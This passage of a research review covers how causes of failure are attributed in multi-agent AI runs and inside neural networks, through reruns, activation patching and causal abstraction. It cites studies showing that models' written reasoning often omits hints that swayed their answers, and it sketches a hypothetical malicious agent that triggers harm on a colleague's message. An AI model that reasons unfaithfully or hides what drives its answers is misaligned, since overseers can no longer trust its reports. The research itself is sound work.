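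Du and Chen also show why causing a failure is not enough for blame. A malicious agent could follow a policy of issuing a harmful command if a particular colleague has sent a message, and behaving properly otherwise. The colleague's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with degree of responsibility 1. Audita therefore counts an agent as culpable only if it both caused the failure and breached a duty. Wright separated causation from breach of duty for the same reason in his analysis of liability.

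### Rerunning the team with one step changed

Instead of asking a model to guess what a correction would have done, one can make the correction and run the team again. Ma and colleagues' program, DoVer, does this in four stages:

1. Divide the log into trials, each consisting of a plan and its execution.
2. Ask a language model to suggest the faulty step in each trial.
3. Rewrite the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step.
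4. Restore the state saved just before the step, and run the team from there three times.

The suggestion is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is refuted if the runs fail and make little progress even though the agents carried out the new instruction, but many cases are inconclusive.

| Tasks | Trials tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
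| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

An inconclusive result can be informative. In one case, DoVer instructed the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

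A successful repair does not prove that the original step was a mistake, since a clearer instruction can make a run succeed even if the original instruction was reasonable. Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. They therefore measure how often DoVer repairs a run rather than how often it agrees with a label.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a single agent's run. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. This produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, the program reran the later steps only for the coding tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome, so those repairs are partly guesses.

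Rerunning helped only slightly in Chen and colleagues' tests on 220 failed runs. A program that could search the full log named the right step in 30.3% of cases, and adding reruns raised this to 33.3%. Accuracy fell to 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed from the log. For a developer with limited time, recording what each agent saw may therefore help more than building a way to replay the run.

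### When a replay differs by chance

Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so a rerun differs from the original in more than the corrected step. Suppose each lookup in the train example goes wrong 20% of the time. If we correct the platform at step 1 and rerun the rest, the second agent looks up the time again and gets it right 80% of the time. Under DoVer's standard of two successes in three, step 1 would then be validated about 90% of the time. Correcting the time at step 2 would never work, because the wrong platform is already in the log. DoVer would therefore tend to validate only the earlier error, although both contributed equally. Under Triantafyllou and colleagues' rule, the second agent would keep the same random draws and repeat its mistake, so neither correction would work alone.

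In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model choose again at a step many times, instead of correcting the step, and measures how often the run still fails. An early, irrelevant step can seem important under this test, because choosing again there also means repeating every later step. Shah's program therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. In the train example, choosing again from step 1 reduces the failure rate from 100% to 36%, but choosing again from step 2 leaves it at 100%, so the program picks step 1 and misses the wrong time.

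For failures that involve several steps, Shah's program can also calculate Shapley values from game theory. It fixes the steps at their actual values one by one, in many different orders, and averages how much each adds to the failure rate. Fixing the wrong platform first raises the rate from 36% to 100%, while fixing it after the wrong time adds nothing. The wrong platform and the wrong time each contribute 32 percentage points on average. In Shah's own test, where two steps caused a failure only jointly, the program gave them nearly equal values, 0.44 and 0.45. But Shah checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

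A replay can also start from an incomplete saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued each copy with fixed rules instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies drew the same random numbers, but not the ones used in the original run. Saving that position made every copy match the original.

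Comparing copies with each other or comparing final results would have missed this error. The final results were the same every time because the rules retried failed tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend rerunning the unedited history and measuring how well the rerun matches the original. None of the replay methods they examined reports this check in full. They did not test whether such mismatches change what a language-model agent does.

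Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. Shah notes that their output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can replay a run exactly.

Editing the log can also create a mismatch between the log and the actual files. If an agent deleted a file and we change only the record of that step, later agents will read that the file exists but won't be able to open it. We also have to restore the file or go back to a point before the deletion.

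### The cost of reruns

DoVer tested 99 trials from 25 failed GAIA runs three times each, or about 12 reruns per failure. Testing every step of a 33-step run, with three proposed corrections per step, takes 99 reruns, which repeat 1,584 later steps in total. Finding two errors that would each cause the failure alone also requires correcting steps in pairs, and 33 steps form 528 pairs. Some actions, such as paying a refund, cannot be repeated safely, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

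### Labels on which experts disagree

Who&When's annotators initially disagreed on about 20% of cases. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake; in five, an orchestrator and a sub-agent shared the fault; and in seven, the labelled step had no clear error. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the others, so low scores on this benchmark are partly due to the labels.

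In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs, which took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% by just one. Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what the team should have done. An expert who expects a web search considers it a mistake to write code first, while another finds both acceptable. This disagreement affects any test that replaces a step with the "correct" one.

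In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. They tested how well models could rank steps by the number of experts who had marked each one, and the models did far better than chance. This is good evidence that models can reproduce expert opinion, but weaker evidence that they can find causes, because nobody reran the teams to check whether the experts were right.

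When the error is planted, experts aren't needed to find it. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, exactly replays the opening steps of successful runs and then inserts failures, which gives 12,326 failed runs with known labels. *AgenTracer* uses planted errors and counterfactual replays to train a small model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Planted errors have their own weaknesses. The run continues afresh after the insertion, and another agent may then make a mistake that would have been enough to cause failure by itself. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers. The insertion can also leave traces. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the planted error in one of the benchmark's eight text-based systems. A program could learn to use this gap to pick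 the right step without identifying why the run failed.

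## What interventions inside a neural network can and cannot show

A developer who has the network itself, and not only a simulator to run it in, can read every value the network computes and overwrite any of them. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a neural network is a complete causal graph, because its equations fully determine how any input becomes an output. In this respect the developer is better placed than someone studying a robot in a building, where the action theory can omit a cause such as the caretaker who also unlocks the door.

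Tests of actual causation start from variables or fluents that somebody chose because they mean something, such as "the door is unlocked". A large language model has no usable list of such variables. It has millions of activations, the numbers that its units compute for a given input, and most of them have no obvious meaning. Researchers also disagree about where to look for meaning. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three views: that information is encoded in single neurons, in linear combinations of many neurons, or in nonlinear combinations.

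### Activation patching

Activation patching intervenes on one of a network's internal variables by replacing its value with the value from a run on a slightly different input. In Mueller's example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter records a unit's activation on "The managers", runs the model on "The manager" with that activation substituted, and measures how much more likely the model becomes to output "are" rather than "is".

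Suppose a toy network has two units, N and C. N is 2 for a singular subject and −2 for a plural one, while C is 1 for both. The network's score for "is" over "are" is 1.5N + C, and it outputs "is" when the score is positive.

| Intervention while the input is "The manager" | N | C | Preference for "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Copy N from "The managers" | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Copy C from "The managers" | 2 | 1 | 4 |
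| Set C to zero | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Copying N reverses the answer, and copying C has no effect. But setting C to zero weakens the preference, so anyone who tested only by zeroing would think that C helps the network tell singular from plural. The two tests disagree about C because they use different alternative values, a choice that Halpern's definition also leaves open. The strength of the preference depends on C being 1 rather than 0, but changing the singular to the plural would never set C to 0.

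This happens in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Zeroing them lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that they help the model recall capitals. But the neurons behaved like C. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

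Patching can also miss intermediate causes in a chain, because many searches keep a component only if changing it changes the final output. Mueller describes a search that found a feature for continuing numbered lists in a small model but did not find what produced it. Treating the feature's activation as the outcome revealed the features that led to it. Early ones detected particular numbers, later ones detected sequences of numbers, and even later ones detected increasing sequences. In the backward search for achievement causes, each cause likewise becomes the next thing to explain.

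### Backup components and redundancy

The but-for test has the same problem inside a network as it had with the robot's key and the remote signal. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one hardly changes the third, so a search that removes one neuron at a time could miss both. Mueller had no confirmed case of this in a large language model, and noted that effects in networks often add up, which leaves each contribution visible.

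There is a well-documented case of preemption in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute most to writing the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately and adding the effects.

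Mueller expected simple removal to find the main component and miss the backup. In this case, removal also understates the main heads' contribution, because the backups compensate when those heads are removed.

Halpern's remedy of holding facts fixed works here, and Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply it directly in *Slaying the Hydra*. While they patch some heads, they pin others further downstream to their values from the original run, so those heads cannot compensate for the patched ones. Without pinning, the backup heads seemed more important than the main heads, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. With pinning, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. Nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, so these scores are averages over many random choices. They can therefore be used to rank heads by importance, but not to determine what caused one particular answer.

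Sarmiento and colleagues object that this kind of test requires imagining things that could not happen. The objection is weaker inside a network, because a program can hold the backup fixed and run the rest of the network exactly according to its equations. The resulting state may still be one that no ordinary input would produce.

Finding the backups is a separate problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main heads are in place. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows:

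growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that matter in any damaged model. It can be used only after someone has identified the main heads.

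Whether an explanation should mention a backup depends on what the explanation is for. A fully dormant backup did not cause the answer, just as the remote signal did not cause the delivery. But a developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about the backup, because deleting only the main heads would have little effect on the behaviour.

Not every behaviour has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the components that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After removing them, the researchers searched again and found no compact replacement in any model, though they could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

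### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Patching can show that a component affects the network's output without showing what the component does. Causal abstraction goes further by matching the network to a small causal model with meaningful variables. The match must hold under interventions as well as when the network runs normally.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. A small neural network for the same task has one unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another that computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is 1. Whether the two units have the same value therefore corresponds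 to the circuit's first check.

To test the match, give the network the input 0000, for which both checks succeed and the circuit outputs 1. Then copy the two units' values from a run on 1000, for which the first check fails. In the circuit, changing only that check turns the output to 0, so the network's output should change in the same way. In general, for a network L, a simpler model H and an intervention i,

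τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model, and τ translates the resulting states. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the simpler model under it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this condition alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version assigns each variable its own group of units. But in large models, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers train an invertible map that recombines the activations into new variables, with the aim of making as many swaps as possible give the expected result.

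### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such demanding tests leave a single explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. The units in each circuit could be read consistently as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

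Larger networks made this worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this experiment had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% matched the candidate algorithms in exactly one way. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not change significantly beyond four tasks.

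A circuit that works without the rest of the network is a sufficient set, much like the sets in the NESS test. There can be several sufficient sets, either overlapping or separate. In the parcel example, the remote signal and the delivery attempt together were also enough to get the parcel inside. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that causal methods return conflicting explanations because networks contain many pathways that would each be enough.

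According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so there is no reason to expect only one. That is true, but Méloux and colleagues fixed the level in advance and still found conflicting explanations. Different circuits may also be interchangeable versions of the same computation, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests this on its own circuits and finds that they are not interchangeable.

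Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic answer. If an explanation lets people predict and control the network, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. This seems right for someone who wants to change the network's behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what produced a particular answer. The researchers also acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that large models might differ, although they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

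### Maps that fit too much

The trained maps cause a further problem. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
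- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Because each layer's state identifies the input, the map can calculate what the algorithm would calculate at that point. After a swap, it can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm would produce. The map itself then implements the algorithm, so the network need not.

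Experiments support this. The researchers took language models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful, and tried to match them to an algorithm for the task with Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records which of the two is the giver. With a flexible map, the model's output matched the algorithm's after 100% of the swaps. On a version of the task with two equality checks, the intermediate results had seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the last when the maps were linear. With flexible maps, this pattern disappeared.

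One map failed when researchers tested it on names that were not in its training data, so a perfect score on familiar inputs is weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues likewise relate the choice of allowable maps to generalization and prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a simple control, running the whole analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it still returns an explanation. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

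*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps to linear ones isn't a sufficient safeguard. Suppose one direction in a model's activations distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one direction. Swapping "the man" for "the woman" along that direction then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number. The researchers trained a linear map that produced this effect in a real language model.

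The same thing can happen with a more plausible explanation. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it carries the one as people do. If so, replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked with a slightly more flexible map than usual. But the direction that distinguished sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Deleting both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

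This is good evidence that the model does not use that feature to add, but it is again a but-for test. As the researchers acknowledge, if the model normally uses the feature but a backup took over after the deletion, accuracy would still have stayed high.

### Tracing a step of reasoning

The strongest positive cases avoid some of these problems by changing an intermediate step and predicting the new answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The study found internal features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Damage to the model might well have stopped it from answering "Austin", but is very unlikely to have made it name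 the capital of the substituted state.

The same study gives evidence of planning. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit", and inserting "green" produced one ending in "green". The planned word was therefore a cause of the wording that led up to it. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

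Yavuz's second experiment tested how many neurons such a result needs. A demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the experiment. Removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the intermediate step. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris, kept those that each of three small models could answer, and then copied 12 neurons' values from a run on the first step alone.

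| Model | Questions tested | Answers that began with the intermediate step | Questions that two separate groups of neurons could each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. The intervention made the intermediate step more likely and the right answer less likely, so it did more than damage the model. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also considerably lowered the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

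The change rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight were enough, depending on the model. The last column of the table gives the number of questions for which two non-overlapping groups of neurons were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate step. Saying that "these 12 neurons caused the change" can therefore credit neurons that weren't needed, a little like saying that all seven votes elected a candidate who needed six.

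This experiment is also weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than the Texas experiment. Yavuz copied the values from the point where the model was about to answer "Simba". Those values may simply have made the model output that name, whether or not it had worked out "Simba" on its way to "Scar". A better test would be to change France to another country and check whether the model gives that country's capital.

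### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from earlier studies that this reasoning is often not a faithful report of what produced the answer, because many plausible stories can justify the same answer afterwards. If it were faithful, much of the work with patches and maps would be unnecessary.

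Without looking inside the network, researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They add something to the prompt that should be irrelevant, check whether the answer changes, and look for the addition in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks, and the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

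*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and then took the cases in which the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are far behind current ones, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the design is still good.

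In these cases the hint passes the but-for test, so reasoning that doesn't mention it omits a real cause. The steps the model wrote may still have contributed. The test detects only hints that change the answer. If a model took its answer from the hint but would otherwise have reached the same one by working through the question, the hint preempted the model's own reasoning, and the comparison would not show that the hint was a cause.

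One can also intervene on a model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that how often the answer changed varied widely between tasks. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the original reasoning may have had no effect on the answer, or it may have produced the answer while the network had another way to reach it.

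Where both are available, comparing a model's written reasoning with internal evidence can show whether they match. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

### Do logic-based systems explain themselves better?

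Rostamigiv and Khan suggest that systems built on explicit logical knowledge may be better suited to explaining behaviour than purely machine-learned systems. Their evidence is the informal example of the drone that avoided a storm. They did not compare their approach with a learned system or test whether people understood the explanation.

A planner that uses an action theory works with the same fluents that appear in the causal chain. When the backward search finds that the robot needed the key to unlock the door, "has the key" is a condition the planner had to satisfy. Nobody has to train a map to find that condition, so there is no risk that a map has linked two unrelated things. For a neural network, even an explanation that passes every swap may be a parasite feature.

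The advantage is smaller for explaining what happened in the world. The planner's action theory may be wrong or incomplete, and a wrong theory will produce a clear but wrong explanation. A logical explanation can also leave out what people want to know, as Rostamigiv and Khan's analysis leaves out the storm.

A planner's reasons for a choice lie in its search, not in its action theory, so how it compares with a network in explaining choices depends on what the developer has recorded. A developer can log the search in terms that already have a meaning, such as costs and deadlines. A log of a network's activations is just as complete but much harder to read.

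The two kinds of system are also less distinct than the claim implies. Rostamigiv and Khan's definition depends on a goal recogniser that they treat as a black box. If that recogniser is a neural network, the explanation of the drone's flight is only as trustworthy as the network, which nobody has explained. The same applies to a robot that plans with logic but uses a neural network to decide whether a door is locked. The causal chain can explain why the robot fetched its key after "the door is locked" entered its model, but not why the network classified an open door as locked.

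Logic-based systems therefore have an advantage where people can write down the relevant facts and rules, as they can for keys, doors and deliveries. But nobody has written an action theory for completing a rhyme or recognising a pedestrian in the rain. A fair test would give a planner and a learned policy the same delivery task, explain both to users, and then change something, such as the cost of the front route. The better explanations would be the ones that helped users predict what each system did next.
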